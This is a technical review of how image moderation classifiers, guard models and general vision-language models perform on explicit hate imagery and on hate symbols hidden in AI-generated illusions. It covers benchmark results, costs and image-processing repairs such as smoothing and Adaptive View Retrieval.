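The 2025 figures describe some of today's products better than others. Q16 and the safety checker are downloadable files, so their results still hold for anyone using the same versions. OpenAI's figures may also be current, because it still offers its moderation model from September 2024 and still lists its hate category as text-only. SafeSearch has no hate category, so it is unlikely to have improved much. The Microsoft results are the least certain to still apply, because Microsoft may have changed the models since the audit and neither of its two services appears in the newer tests by Alecci, Lv and their colleagues.

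Several products that advertise detection of hate symbols, including Amazon Rekognition, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Hive and Sightengine, appear to have no published results on hateful illusions. Testing these would be more useful than testing another product without a hate category.

Such a test would be fairly small, at 1,893 queries per product before any repeats if it used the same images as the 2025 audit. TrustAIRLab's code page provides scripts for SafeSearch, Azure, Q16 and the safety checker.

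## Specialist classifiers compared with general models

The best general models catch more openly hateful images than specialist classifiers do, but they also flag more harmless ones. In published tests on hateful illusions, neither kind has done much better than guessing, except for detectors trained on illusions. A buyer therefore has to choose between them mainly on performance on explicit hate, cost and flexibility, and needs a separate solution for illusions.

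### Explicit hate in UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed direct comparison on explicit images. The researchers searched a public collection of web images and an online gallery of AI-generated ones for terms related to 11 kinds of unsafe content. They labelled the results by hand and kept 10,146 images, about 40% of them unsafe. They then tested eight classifiers. Five were conventional, including Q16 and the Stable Diffusion safety checker, and three used general VLMs: GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Each VLM answered three prompts per image, and the majority answer determined its classification.

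The hate category has 990 images, of which 160 are hateful. The study reports F1, which combines the hit rate with precision and does not count correctly passed images. Q16 had the highest F1 on hate, followed by GPT-4V. The counts, precision and balanced accuracy in the table follow from the published error rates.

| | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hateful images missed | 0.306 (about 49 of 160) | 0.144 (about 23 of 160) |
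| Share of harmless images flagged | 0.166 (about 138 of 830) | 0.425 (about 353 of 830) |
| Precision | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| F1 | 0.533 | 0.423 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.72 |

GPT-4V caught about 26 more hateful images than Q16, but it also wrongly flagged about 215 more harmless ones, or roughly eight for each extra hateful image caught. A platform might accept that ratio if human moderators check every flagged image. But if only one upload in 1,000 were hateful, the same error rates would mean about 1,600 extra false alarms for each extra hateful image caught.

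Those false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary uploads. The harmless images came from searches for terms such as "Celtic cross", so many of them are likely to resemble hateful ones. The researchers also counted a VLM's refusal to answer as "unsafe". The labels are uncertain too, since the annotators' Fleiss' kappa was only 0.47, compared with 0.783 for the hateful illusions.

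The other three systems that cover hate did poorly. The classifier MultiHeaded had an F1 of 0.292, InstructBLIP 0.270 and LLaVA 0.210, while flagging all 990 images would have given 0.278. So GPT-4V's advantage in catching hate doesn't extend to the smaller VLMs. Even the two best systems missed some well-known symbols, including a tattooed swastika and the Happy Merchant.

Across all 11 categories, GPT-4V had the highest F1, 0.709. A platform that wants one system for many kinds of harm could reasonably choose it, even though Q16 did better on hate.

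### AI-generated images, prompts and cost

The two leading systems, Q16 and GPT-4V, scored much lower on AI-generated images in the hate category than on web images. Q16's F1 fell from 0.641 to 0.336, and GPT-4V's fell from 0.556 to 0.254. More than half of each drop comes from hateful images being rarer in the AI-generated group, where they make up 10% of the images, compared with about 22% in the web group. When hateful images are rarer, false alarms make up more of the flags, which lowers F1. If Q16 had kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate on both groups, its F1 would still have fallen from about 0.60 to 0.43. The rest of the drop may reflect a real weakness, but only 44 of the AI-generated images are hateful, too few to measure it well.

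A small experiment in the same study tested the effect of style more directly. The researchers took sexual and violent photographs that specialist classifiers had correctly flagged, and remade them to look like oil paintings or as grids of smaller pictures. After discarding versions whose content had changed, they had 17 photographs and 153 variations. Q16 and two classifiers for sexual content generally made more mistakes as the painted style became stronger or the grid larger. The experiment included no hate images and no VLMs, so it cannot show whether general models classify restyled hateful images more accurately.

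A general model's results depend on how the prompt is worded. When the researchers only asked GPT-4V to classify each image as safe or unsafe, its overall F1 was 0.61. Adding a definition of the relevant category raised it to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition as well raised it to 0.71. That gain of 0.10 is about as large as the gap between Q16 and GPT-4V on hate, so an auditor who compares a classifier with a poorly prompted VLM may be measuring the prompt more than the model.

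Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. At that rate, a platform with a million uploads a day would pay about $20,000 a day, or three times as much if it used three prompts per image. Qu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V was impractical for large image collections. These figures are from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the model, so a buyer would need to measure current prices and speeds.

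### Guard models tested in 2025 and 2026

Guard models are meant to combine a VLM's flexibility with a classifier's speed. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared their own guard model with two general models and two older guard models. The table gives accuracy across all kinds of harm, first on UnsafeBench and then on two datasets the team built.

| Model | Kind | UnsafeBench | VisionHarm-T | VisionHarm-C | Seconds per image |
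|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVision-8B | Guard | 0.714 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.703 | 0.834 | 0.758 | 5.011 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | General | 0.643 | 0.534 | 0.751 | 4.836 |
| LlavaGuard-34B | Guard | 0.616 | 0.727 | 0.545 | 2.184 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard | 0.484 | 0.284 | 0.475 | 0.417 |

SafeVision beat GPT-4o by 9 and 16 percentage points on its developers' own datasets, but by only one point on UnsafeBench. Its clearest advantage is that it was 16 times as fast. On UnsafeBench, both general models beat the two older guard models, so fine-tuning for safety doesn't always help.

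Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, report a much larger advantage for a specialist. Their guard model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The larger version, with 7 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 92.4% on image benchmarks, against 47.4% for the general model Qwen3-Omni and 38.8% for Llama Guard 4. But four of the five image benchmarks, including UnsafeBench, come from collections that also supplied its training data. Even test images that are new to the model can share sources and labelling style with its training images. This gives it an advantage over a general model, which it would not have on a platform's own uploads.

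These averages cover many kinds of harm, so a model could score well overall and still be weak on hate. *UnsafeBench* and *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* report separate F1 scores for hate on the same benchmark.

| System | Kind | F1 on hate |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | Classifier | 0.533 |
| SafeGuard-VL | Guard | 0.506 |
| GPT-4V | General | 0.423 |
| MultiHeaded | Classifier | 0.292 |
| *Flagging every image* | | *0.278* |
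| InstructBLIP | General | 0.270 |
| QwenGuard-7B | Guard | 0.263 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | General | 0.253 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 0.245 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Guard | 0.241 |
| Llama Guard | Guard | 0.000 |

SafeGuard-VL, the guard model introduced in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, easily has the best hate score in that paper's comparison, but the comparison leaves out Q16, a 2022 classifier that scored slightly higher. The other guard models scored lower than they would have by flagging every image. A model that flags only a few images gets a low F1 even if those flags are correct, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model cannot recognise hate. Such a model would still miss most of the hate on a platform. Llama Guard scored zero, which means that it caught no hateful images.

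The same paper shows how guard models can fail when the rules change. The researchers used an image editor to make unsafe pictures safe with as few changes as possible, such as replacing a weapon with a camera. People labelled about 60 of these pairs under five policies, ranging from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, scored 48.7 on average, ahead of LlavaGuard-7B (44.2), QwenGuard-7B (32.8), ShieldGemma 2 (27.5) and Llama Guard (22.7). A version of SafeGuard-VL trained on similar edited pairs scored 49.4, but with so few images, the difference is too small to show that it is better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

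QwenGuard's results suggest why this happens. Its developers trained it under a single policy, and it seems to have learned that policy rather than how to apply policies in general. It scored 84.6 on the benchmark that matches its training data, compared with 57.1 for the general model, but scored lower than the general model once the policy changed. It had also lost some of its ability to follow other instructions, and answered a multiple-choice question about traffic with a safety assessment of the street. A buyer who plans to write custom rules should therefore test a guard model on those rules, including some that contradict its usual ones.

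### General models on hateful illusions

In the 2025 audit, Qu and colleagues tested nine general VLMs on the same 1,571 hateful illusions they had used to test the six moderation classifiers. The next table gives hit rates, except in the last column. "Yes or no" is the average across three yes-or-no prompts, two of which contain hints.

| Model | Explicit slurs | Explicit symbols | Hidden slurs, yes or no | Hidden symbols, yes or no | Hidden slurs, step by step | Hidden symbols, step by step | False alarms on digits |
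|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.826 | 0.538 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.870 | 0.897 | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2 | 0.870 | 0.897 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.261 | 0.590 | 0.022 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-Next | 0.087 | 0.436 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 0.09 |
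| Qwen-VL | 0.739 | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.00 |
| CogVLM | 0.348 | 0.795 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| CogVLM-2 | 0.391 | 0.179 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.009 | Not reported |

On explicit images, the VLMs had an average hit rate of 0.599 for slurs and 0.684 for symbols, about twice the averages for the six classifiers. Part of that gap is because some classifiers have no hate category. The difference is small when the comparison is with Q16 alone. Each Gemini model flagged 55 of the 62 explicit images, and Q16 flagged 49.

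Hiding the message removed almost all of the VLMs' advantage. GPT-4o flagged every explicit image but only 2.3% of hidden slurs and 3.2% of hidden symbols. However, the researchers had used GPT-4o to select the explicit images. The best results with yes-or-no prompts were 0.030 for slurs (Gemini 2) and 0.046 for symbols (LLaVA-1.5). The paper's text gives slightly higher figures than its table.

Qu and colleagues did not publish separate results for the three yes-or-no prompts, so it is unclear how much the hints helped. The averages do limit how well any one prompt could have done. If all of GPT-4o's hits on symbols had come from one prompt, that prompt would have caught 9.6% of the symbols. For LLaVA-1.5, the limit is 13.8%, and no other model had a higher limit on symbols. Most illusions would therefore have passed even if the platform had known to warn the model.

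The step-by-step prompt told the models to blur the image, shrink it, increase its contrast and look for a pattern before deciding. With this prompt, seven of the nine models caught fewer hidden messages of both kinds, and GPT-4o's hit rate fell to 0.4%. This was a weak test of step-by-step reasoning. The audit doesn't mention giving the models tools to edit the image, and the prompt ended by asking for a yes or no without explanation, so they couldn't write out the steps either.

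LLaVA-Next was the one clear exception, with the best VLM hit rates in the audit, 0.102 for hidden slurs and 0.090 for hidden symbols. It probably wasn't detecting the hidden messages, because its false-alarm rate on harmless digit illusions was 0.09, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.50, the same as guessing. With the yes-or-no prompts, it had flagged only 8.7% of slurs in plain view, which a model able to read hidden slurs should catch easily. The step-by-step prompt may just have made it more likely to answer "yes".

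That comparison is uncertain because the audit doesn't state which prompts produced the false-alarm rates. GPT-4V's figures are also hard to explain, because it flagged 10% of the digit illusions but only about 1% of the hateful ones, whichever kind of prompt the researchers used.

There is better evidence of real detection for Gemini 2, but its detection rate was very low. With the yes-or-no prompts, it flagged about 6% of the easily visible illusions, none of the faint ones and none of the digits. It missed about 96% of the illusions overall, and its balanced accuracy was 0.52, about the same as Q16's.

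### Newer models and models with image tools

Developers have retired or replaced most of the models in the 2025 audit. The newest general models with published results on hidden harmful words appear to be three from 2025, which Li and colleagues tested along with GPT-4o and others. The table shows how often each model read the words in plain text, how often it read them when a whole scene was arranged to form them, and how often it judged the posts with hidden words harmful.

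| Model | Plain words read | Hidden words read | Posts with hidden words judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4 | 97.7% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.7% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

People who knew to look for hidden words read about 96% of them. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Qwen2.5-VL read 0.6% of the hidden words with 72 billion parameters and 0.5% with 7 billion. Adding three worked examples to the prompt also made almost no difference. These results suggest that the failure in the 2025 audit was not limited to the models or images in it. But hate speech is only one of five kinds of harm in the set, and the test used hidden words rather than symbols.

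An auditor should not take a "harmful" verdict as proof that a model found the hidden message. LLaVA-1.5-13B judged 38.9% of the posts with hidden words to be harmful, but it read only 0.4% of the words, and none in the posts it judged harmful. Those verdicts still counted as correct because every post in the test was harmful.

No one appears to have published a test of the leading models of 2026 on hateful illusions, with or without tools for editing images. This is the most important gap in the comparison. A model that can crop, resize or filter an image could shrink it to look for a hidden message, as people do, but the older results can't show whether it would do so without a hint.

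Two studies of other illusions offer some indirect evidence. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, collected 650 photographs that mislead people, for example through odd shadows or perspective, and wrote more than 3,000 questions about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.4% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59.2%, compared with 33.3% for the much older LLaVA-1.6. On photographs in which one thing resembles another, the category closest to hidden shapes, GPT-5.5 scored 69.0% and LLaVA-1.6 scored 36.9%. Newer models are better at these questions, but many of the questions direct the model to a particular object, whereas a moderation system has to detect the hidden shape without that help. Giving a model more reasoning time didn't consistently improve its answers, and models often gave noncommittal answers to hard questions.

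Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave VLMs tools that produced annotated copies of an image for the models to consult while reasoning. The images were classic optical illusions, some altered to remove the illusion. Without the tools, the models overwhelmingly reported an illusion in both the original and altered images. The tools helped, but models sometimes measured an image accurately and then drew the wrong conclusion from their own annotations. Compression artefacts also led to more false alarms.

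A moderation model with tools could make similar mistakes by finding slurs in ordinary foliage. An auditor should therefore test it once with the image alone and once with tools, using the same neutral prompt and harmless controls. The log should include every edited copy the model makes, so that the auditor can tell whether the model missed a message because it never tried a useful view or because it misread one. The log should also record time and cost, since a model that examines ten copies of each image could be far too expensive to run on every upload.

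### Strengths of each kind

Moderation classifiers are usually cheap, and a downloadable one gives the same score for the same file year after year. Operators can also use the scores to adjust the threshold precisely. The main limitation of these classifiers is that their categories are fixed. In the SafeVision tests, the nudity classifier NudeNet caught none of the images of weapons or smoking, because its developers had never trained it to detect them. If extremists adopt a new symbol, a platform with a conventional classifier may have to collect examples of the symbol and retrain the classifier.

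General models can check for almost anything that an operator can describe, and a platform can change its rules by editing the prompt. They can also explain their decisions, which helps moderators check them and users appeal them. But results vary with the prompt and sometimes between identical queries, and the company behind an online model can replace it. Explanations are also no use when the model misses the hidden message. For example, a model that detects only a forest will describe the trees fluently and leave out the message they hide.

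Classifiers are no longer clearly the faster option. Xu and colleagues measured 0.562 seconds per image for Q16 and 0.211 for Microsoft's Azure service. SafeVision took 0.065 seconds when it returned only a label and 0.313 when it also gave an explanation. Users can also describe new categories to SafeVision in words. The 8-billion-parameter version handled eight unfamiliar categories about as well as general models did, but the 2-billion-parameter version tended to use the categories from its training instead. Custom policies may therefore require a larger and slower model.

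Tiny changes to an image's pixels also caused fewer errors in VLMs than in conventional classifiers. When UnsafeBench altered images that each system had classified correctly, LLaVA and InstructBLIP still classified 56% to 73% of them correctly on average, compared with 29% to 51% for the conventional classifiers. It didn't test GPT-4V this way. The advantage doesn't extend to illusions, where the change is large and the models fail to recognize its meaning.

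For explicit hate, a platform with stable rules and very many uploads will usually do best with a specialist classifier that performs well on the platform's own images. A general model is easier to justify when there are fewer uploads, the rules change often, or cases need a written reason. For hateful illusions, published results give no good reason to prefer a standard classifier or an older general model, and newer general models need testing before anyone relies on them.

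### Using both

A platform can run a cheap classifier on every upload and send only some images to a general model. The following example applies the UnsafeBench error rates for hate to 100,000 uploads, of which 1,000 openly show hate. It assumes that the two systems make mistakes independently and that GPT-4V costs two cents per image.

| Rule | Hateful images flagged (of 1,000) | Harmless images flagged (of 99,000) | GPT-4V cost |
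|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 alone | 694 | 16,434 | $0 |
| GPT-4V alone | 856 | 42,075 | $2,000 |
| Flag if both agree | 594 | 6,985 | $343 |
| Flag if either objects | 956 | 51,525 | $1,657 |

Requiring both systems to flag an image removes more than half of Q16's false alarms at about a sixth of the cost of using GPT-4V on everything, but it also misses 100 hateful images that Q16 caught. Requiring only one system to flag an image catches nearly all the hateful images but also flags more than half of the harmless ones. A platform could set two thresholds on the classifier's score, passing low-scoring images, sending high-scoring ones straight to moderators and using the general model only for those in between.

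Real systems may well miss the same images, which would change these numbers. Depending on the overlap, the rule that requires agreement could catch anywhere from 550 to 694 of the hateful images. UnsafeBench doesn't establish how large the overlap is, because its figures conflict. It reports 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V missed, but GPT-4V's miss rate implies only about 23 misses in the whole hate category. A buyer should therefore measure the combined system instead of calculating its performance from separate results.

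This arrangement has a serious flaw for illusions, because the general model receives only the images that the classifier flags. Q16 flagged 23% of the hateful illusions, so a system that used it as the first filter could catch at most 23%, however good the second model was. If the second model were GPT-4o, performing as it did in the audit, the system could catch at most about 3%.

A better first filter would look for any hidden large-scale shape, harmless or not, and let a general model or a person decide what the shape means. The detector by Chen and Soydaner could support such a system. It compares several altered versions of each image with a library of known messages, and can show a moderator the version it relied on and the closest match. Operators can add a symbol to the library without retraining the detector, although it performs worse on families of symbols it wasn't trained on.

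General models can also help before a specialist classifier is deployed. Xu and colleagues used four VLMs to check the images they collected for training, and GPT-4o to analyse SafeVision's mistakes and revise its policy between training rounds. The platform then pays for the large model during development instead of for every upload. However, the large model's blind spots can end up in the training data, so it would be unwise to use a model that cannot detect hidden messages to select examples of hidden hate.

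A platform has to check what it lets through, whether it uses specialist classifiers, general models or both. Checking a random sample of passed images works for common kinds of hate, but if only one upload in 10,000 were a hateful illusion, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one. A more practical method is to send known hateful illusions and harmless ones through a private copy of the full system and record the stage at which each is flagged or passed.

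## Why hidden messages are missed and which repairs work

A system can miss a hidden slur because it can't read the word, or because it reads the word but doesn't classify it as hateful. Rewriting the policy or the prompt may help only in the second case. The published evidence points mostly to the first, and several repairs make hidden messages much easier for models to read. It is less certain how many harmless images the repaired systems would flag.

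### Telling a failure to see from a failure to judge

An auditor can find out why a system missed a hidden message by running several tests. Showing the message openly confirms that the system flags it when it is visible. Asking what is hidden in the illusion, without mentioning harm, tests whether the model can see the message. Repeating the question with harmless messages, such as digits, removes harmful content as a reason for the model to refuse. The auditor then alters the illusion to make the hateful message stand out and asks again. If the model now names and flags the message, it could already recognize it as hateful and missed it only because it couldn't see it clearly. A moderation classifier can't name what it sees, so the auditor has to compare its flags on altered hateful illusions with its flags on harmless ones altered in the same way.

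The hit rate can be split into a part that depends on seeing and a part that depends on judging:

hit rate = s × j + (1 − s) × g

Here *s* is the share of hidden messages that the model names, *j* is the share it flags among those it names, and *g* is the share it flags among those it doesn't name. A high *g* means the model often flags images for some other reason.

The study of camouflaged posts by Li and colleagues recorded reading and judging separately, so these values can be calculated for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

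| Form of the harmful word | Words read (*s*) | Judged harmful if read (*j*) | Judged harmful if not read (*g*) | All posts judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 100% | 95% | – | 94.6% |
| Made of objects | 70.4% | 96% | 30% | 76.6% |
| Hidden in a scene | 0.5% | 100% | 30% | 30.8% |

The model judged nearly every post correctly when it could read the word, and called about 30% of posts harmful when it could not, in both kinds of picture. Its overall score fell from 76.6% to 30.8% because it stopped reading the words. The values of *j* are high partly because the researchers kept only posts that the model had judged harmful as text. Even so, Qwen3-VL-30B did less well, and its failure was in judging rather than reading, since it read 99.7% of the plain words but judged only 78.7% of those posts harmful.

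Qu and colleagues also asked the nine VLMs to describe the hateful illusions and the digit illusions. Gemini 2 did best on digits, naming 9.5% of them, while GPT-4o named 7.4% and Qwen-VL none. A hate policy would not stop a model from naming a digit, so the models evidently had trouble seeing the digits. The digit results are also more reliable evidence than the symbol results, because the automatic judge accepted an answer about a symbol if it merely called the image offensive.

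The true rates for digits may be somewhat higher. One of the three prompts only asked what was in the image. Another asked for hateful messages and told the model to answer "None" if it found none, so a model that saw a 7 could correctly answer "None". If Qu and colleagues used this wording for digits too and averaged the three prompts, Gemini 2 might have named up to 28.5% of the digits with the remaining prompt, which would still mean it missed most of them.

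### Shrinking the image

Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, tested whether a simple change to the image would help VLMs find hidden content. Their dataset, HC-Bench, has 112 AI-generated scenes. Half hide a word and half hide an object, such as a cat or a cathedral. They asked 11 VLMs what each image contained and whether anything was hidden in it. If a model failed, they asked again with the answer in the question, such as whether the image contained the words "New York".

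No model scored above 5.4% on words or objects without the hint, and the highest score with it was 10.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored zero even when agreeing with the hint would apparently have been enough. When the researchers shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model scored between 91% and 100%. Because they had not retrained the models, the results suggest that the models could already recognize the words and objects but could not find them in the full-size images.

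The scores after shrinking are probably too high. Every image in HC-Bench has hidden content, so a model that invented hidden objects would not lose points for it. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the researchers gave hints with the shrunken images, or whether each model got one size or several.

Later tests found much smaller gains, or a loss. *ControlTrace* repeated the experiment on 84 of the images with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without hints and with automatic scoring. On shrunken images, the model named 14% to 30% of the objects and 25% to 57% of the words, depending on the size and question, compared with 3.6% of each at full size. Chen and Soydaner tried a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and shrinking lowered its score on all 112 images from 17.0% to 2.7%. Shrinking can therefore reveal hidden content, but an auditor has to test it on the model the platform will use.

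Chen and Soydaner raised the smaller model's score to 98.2% by showing it seven altered versions of each image, but they counted an image as correct if any of the seven answers was right. Under that rule, seven independent answers, each with a 20% chance of being right, would score 79% on average. A platform wouldn't know which of the seven answers was right. In the *ControlTrace* tests on other images, at least one of the seven answers was right for 45.1% of hidden shapes, but the most common answer was right for only 19.4%.

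### Why removing detail helps

A hidden word is usually a large pattern of slightly lighter and darker areas, while leaves, bricks and windows vary sharply from one pixel to the next. Shrinking the image replaces each block of pixels with roughly its average, so the sharp variations largely cancel out and the large pattern remains.

Suppose a forest scene is 512 pixels wide and the texture of the leaves makes pixel brightness vary with a standard deviation of 40 levels. A hidden letter is on average 10 levels darker than its surroundings, so it is a quarter as strong as the texture. Shrinking the image to 32 pixels wide averages blocks of 16 × 16 = 256 pixels. If the texture varies independently from pixel to pixel, its standard deviation falls to 40 / √256 = 2.5 levels. The letter is still 10 levels darker, so it is now four times as strong as the texture. The actual gain is smaller because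 neighbouring pixels in real scenes are often alike. Shrinking the image too far also destroys the letter by merging its strokes.

*SMSP* provides evidence for this explanation. It found far more fine detail in illusions than in the same characters printed on white. It also mapped the areas that CLIP's vision encoder weighted most heavily. In the illusions, 59.6% of those areas lay on the hidden character. Removing fine detail raised the share to 73.7%, and shrinking the image as well raised it to 88.3%. Such maps are only a rough guide to what a model uses, but Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro also read more characters as the detail was reduced.

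Li, Cai and Wang offer the related explanation that large images fill the model's input with repetitive information. They found about 1,000 near-identical pieces of image data in large images and about 10 in shrunken ones. But a small image produces far fewer pieces in total, so the number of repeated ones would fall anyway.

*SMSP* bases its repair on these findings. The repair gives a model the original image and three copies, each smoothed by a different amount to remove detail. The amounts differ because strong smoothing suits large patterns, while mild smoothing preserves small ones. The table shows the share of characters that each of four models read. All columns except the first are for characters hidden in realistic scenes.

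| Model | Printed on white | Hidden, unaltered | Told to imagine squinting | Original and three smoothed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 77.2% |

Telling a model to imagine squinting hardly helped, but altering the image to mimic the effect of squinting helped every model tested. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so an auditor would need to repeat the test on the newer ones.

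GPT-5.2 failed to name most of the hateful messages in a sample from HatefulIllusion, even when smoothing the images made the messages clear. It named only 27.0%, while Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro named about 70%. The gap was smaller for hidden animals, clothes and digits, where GPT-5.2 named 69.1%, about 10 percentage points behind the other two. GPT-5.2 may have declined to repeat slurs, which the scoring would count as a wrong answer, or it may not have known the symbols. An auditor could find out by reading its answers and by asking it for a yes-or-no verdict on the same smoothed images.

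### What the vision encoder keeps

Qu and colleagues looked for the cause in CLIP's vision encoder, which several of the systems they tested use. They plotted the illusions' embeddings in two dimensions, using a method that keeps similar embeddings close together. The images clustered by surface scene, whatever message they hid. Their embeddings were also closer to descriptions of the scene than to the text of the message. When the researchers mapped the image areas that CLIP associated with particular words, CLIP located "truck" and "red bricks" correctly but not the hidden misogynist symbol.

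CLIP may have learned to ignore hidden messages because its training data contained few AI-generated illusions and most captions describe what is most obvious in a picture. CLIP also produces the same embedding each time it processes an image, whereas a person can look again in a different way.

The clusters show that the scene dominates the embedding, but the embedding may still contain the message. If the scene accounted for 95% of the differences between embeddings and the message for 5%, the map would still group images by scene, but a classifier trained to ignore the scene could use the other 5%.

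Chen and Soydaner's results suggest that CLIP keeps some of the message. They trained a detector on CLIP's embeddings of the unaltered images, without changing CLIP, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5% on messages excluded from training. Hateful and digit illusions appear to use the same scenes, so the scenes alone can't easily explain this result. The detector might have used some other difference between the two groups, but the simplest explanation is that part of the hidden shape survives in the embeddings.

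Qu and colleagues got a much lower result, 0.622, with a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding with a threshold. Guessing would give about 0.5, since about half of their images were harmless. With roughly 600 test images, 0.622 is too high to be chance if the images are independent, but it is still weak.

Several differences could explain the gap between 0.622 and 79.5%. Chen and Soydaner's detector is more complex than a weighted sum, and they trained it to match images with known messages. Their harmless illusions hide only digits, while those of Qu and colleagues also hide objects, such as apples and chairs, and the written names of digits and objects. A slur is harder to tell from the word "chair" than from a 7. Running both detectors on the same images would show how much each difference matters.

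The failure may also arise after the encoder. *Position* (2025) argues that VLMs lose spatial detail when they convert a picture into a form suited to language, and reports near-zero scores on hidden text even when the prompt included worked examples. That could well be part of the problem, but existing models can read many hidden messages without a redesign if the image is smoothed first.

### Blurring and contrast

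Qu and colleagues tested ways of altering the images before moderation, including blurring, shrinking, changing the contrast and tracing edges. The best combination was a blur followed by histogram equalisation, which spreads the brightness values over the full range and makes faint light and dark areas easier to tell apart. With it, GPT-4o's hit rate rose from 0.03 to 0.70 and Q16's from 0.21 to 0.82. It isn't clear which images these figures cover, because Q16's starting rate of 0.21 matches its result on hidden slurs, while its rate on all the illusions was 0.23.

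The paper reports false-alarm rates only for unaltered digit illusions, not for the altered images. A blurred, high-contrast picture can look dark and strange, and Q16 might flag it for that reason. The next table shows what balanced accuracy would be at several assumed false-alarm rates.

| Assumed false-alarm rate on altered harmless illusions | GPT-4o (hit rate 0.70) | Q16 (hit rate 0.82) |
|---|---|---|
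| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The repaired systems could be good detectors or no better than guessing. For Q16, anyone could run the missing test.

*SMSP* gives some evidence that blurring and equalisation reveal real messages. On its sample from HatefulIllusion, the treatment raised the share of messages that Qwen3-VL-8B named correctly from 4.3% to 63.5%. A model that only flagged strange pictures would not name the right symbol so often. But the same treatment raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on characters hidden in scenes only from 3.5% to 8.2%.

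Smoothing also makes ordinary pictures hard to interpret. On MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images, it cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 71.0% to 24.0%, about what guessing would give. A platform would therefore have to examine the original as well. Giving the model the original and three smoothed copies kept its accuracy at 68.0%, but raised the time per image from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds and nearly tripled the amount of input.

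Chen and Soydaner also tested fixed filters, and none exceeded about 60% balanced accuracy on hateful and digit illusions. This suggests that a filter can raise hits and false alarms together. The test used CLIP without further training, so the result may not hold for GPT-4o or Q16. GPT-4o may be much better at reading a blurred word, and Q16 has its own trained classifier on top of CLIP.

*ControlTrace* provides the most useful independent comparison, using 6,000 illusions that hide neutral shapes and words. It also introduces a method that trains a small network on illusions paired with the black-and-white patterns used to make them. The network estimates the pattern in a new image, and a VLM then names the pattern. All the methods in the table used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the content.

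| Method | Hidden shapes named | Hidden words named | Ordinary photographs wrongly said to hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 6.3% | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Shrinking to 40 pixels | 19.4% | 53.6% | 10.5% |
| Blur and equalisation | 29.5% | 56.3% | Not tested |
| Original and three smoothed copies | 33.3% | 63.4% | 9.0% |
| Seven views, most common answer | 19.4% | 23.0% | 1.5% |
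| Recovered pattern (*ControlTrace*) | 60.2% | 61.6% | 5.3% |

Simple smoothing works much better for words than for shapes, so a repair that reveals slurs may still miss many symbols. The false reports come from a separate test that let the model answer "none". In that test, the model named only 0.7% of the faintest shapes after shrinking and 36.3% with the recovered patterns. The paper doesn't report how many of the faintest shapes people can read, so some of the misses may not matter for moderation. The prompt may also have caused some of the false reports, since a model told to expect a hidden object might name a dog in plain view.

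### How Adaptive View Retrieval works

Chen and Soydaner's detector, Adaptive View Retrieval, combines several alterations. It needs a library of templates, which are plain pictures of known messages, including hateful ones and digits.

The system starts by making seven views of the uploaded image. One is the original, one has stronger contrast, one shows the edges joined into outlines, and one is heavily smoothed. The other three separate a possible figure from its background: a black-and-white mask, the same mask inverted, and the figure in its original colours on a plain background. The system makes the same seven views of every template, so that it can compare each view of the upload with the matching view of the template.

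CLIP turns each view into an embedding, and a small trained network adjusts the embeddings to make matching messages more similar. Another trained component, the gate, looks at the upload and gives each view a weight. The weights add up to 1. The score for a template is

score = τ × (α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α₇c₇)

where *α* is the weight of a view, *c* is the similarity between the upload and the template in that view, and *τ* is a scaling factor that is the same for every template. The template with the highest score is the system's best guess at the hidden message.

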